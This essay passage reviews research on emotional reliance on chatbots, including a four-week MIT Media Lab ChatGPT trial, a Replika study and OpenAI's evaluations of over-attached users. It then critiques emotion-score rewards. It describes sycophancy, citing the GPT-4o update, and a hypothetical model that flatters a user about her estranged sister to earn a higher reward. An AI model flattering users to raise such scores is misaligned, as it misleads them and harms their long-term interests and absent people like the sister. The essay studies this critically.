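One sycophantic conversation can affect a decision, but reliance takes longer to develop, so studies of it need to follow people for weeks. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an MIT Media Lab trial in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use, mostly with established questionnaires.

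Everyone in that trial used ChatGPT, so the trial can show which kind of use is worse but not whether people would be better off without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) addresses this by assigning some people to chat with the companion app Replika and others to an activity without AI. It also examines whether lonely people are more likely to see the chatbot as human, and whether this view changes how they get on with other people.

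Developers instead measure reliance by looking for signs of it in conversations. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) defines the problem as attachment to the model at the expense of a user's relationships, well-being or obligations. The company estimated that 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened attachment in a given week. That would be 750,000 of the 500 million weekly users that OpenAI reported in April 2025.

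OpenAI also tests its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations with users who seem too attached to the model. In October 2025, its automated graders rated the updated GPT-5's replies acceptable in 97% of them, up from 50% for the previous version. In a separate review of 507 replies, clinicians found 42% fewer unacceptable ones from the new model than from GPT-4o. That is a much smaller improvement, though the baseline models differ. Clinicians agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time across this and the other mental health reviews, so an automated score can't be as precise as "97%" suggests.

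OpenAI has since made reliance part of its standard safety testing, which is an improvement on its testing in April 2025. But these tests grade the model's replies and don't measure what users do afterward. A lonely user might get a good reply encouraging them to see friends and still spend the evening talking to the model.

### Why a better mood is the wrong goal

These findings concern different versions of the target. The warmth experiments mostly concern users' longer-term interests, since people need correct medical answers whether or not they enjoy getting them. They provide little evidence about accurate understanding, because nobody measured whether the warm models read people better or worse than the originals. The GPT-4o update shows the danger of aiming for satisfaction, and Cheng and colleagues show that what satisfies users can go against their interests. Studies of reliance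 concern users' interests over weeks or months.

The emotion score used as a reward in training with simulated users should be grouped with measures of satisfaction. It records how the user feels when the chat ends, before most of the consequences are known. Suppose the user with the silent sister asks whether to stop speaking to her. One model says that the sister is obviously jealous and that the user deserves better, and the conversation ends with an emotion score of 85. Another asks whether the user has tried ringing her, which irritates the user, and the conversation ends with a score of 60. The first model's reward would be 0.25 higher, even if the sister was silent because she was in hospital.

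The score also leaves out the sister, who has a stake in the outcome but isn't part of the conversation. And because it counts each chat separately, a lonely person who feels better after talking to a chatbot every night would produce the same long series of high scores whether they were also seeing their friends or had stopped answering their friends' calls.
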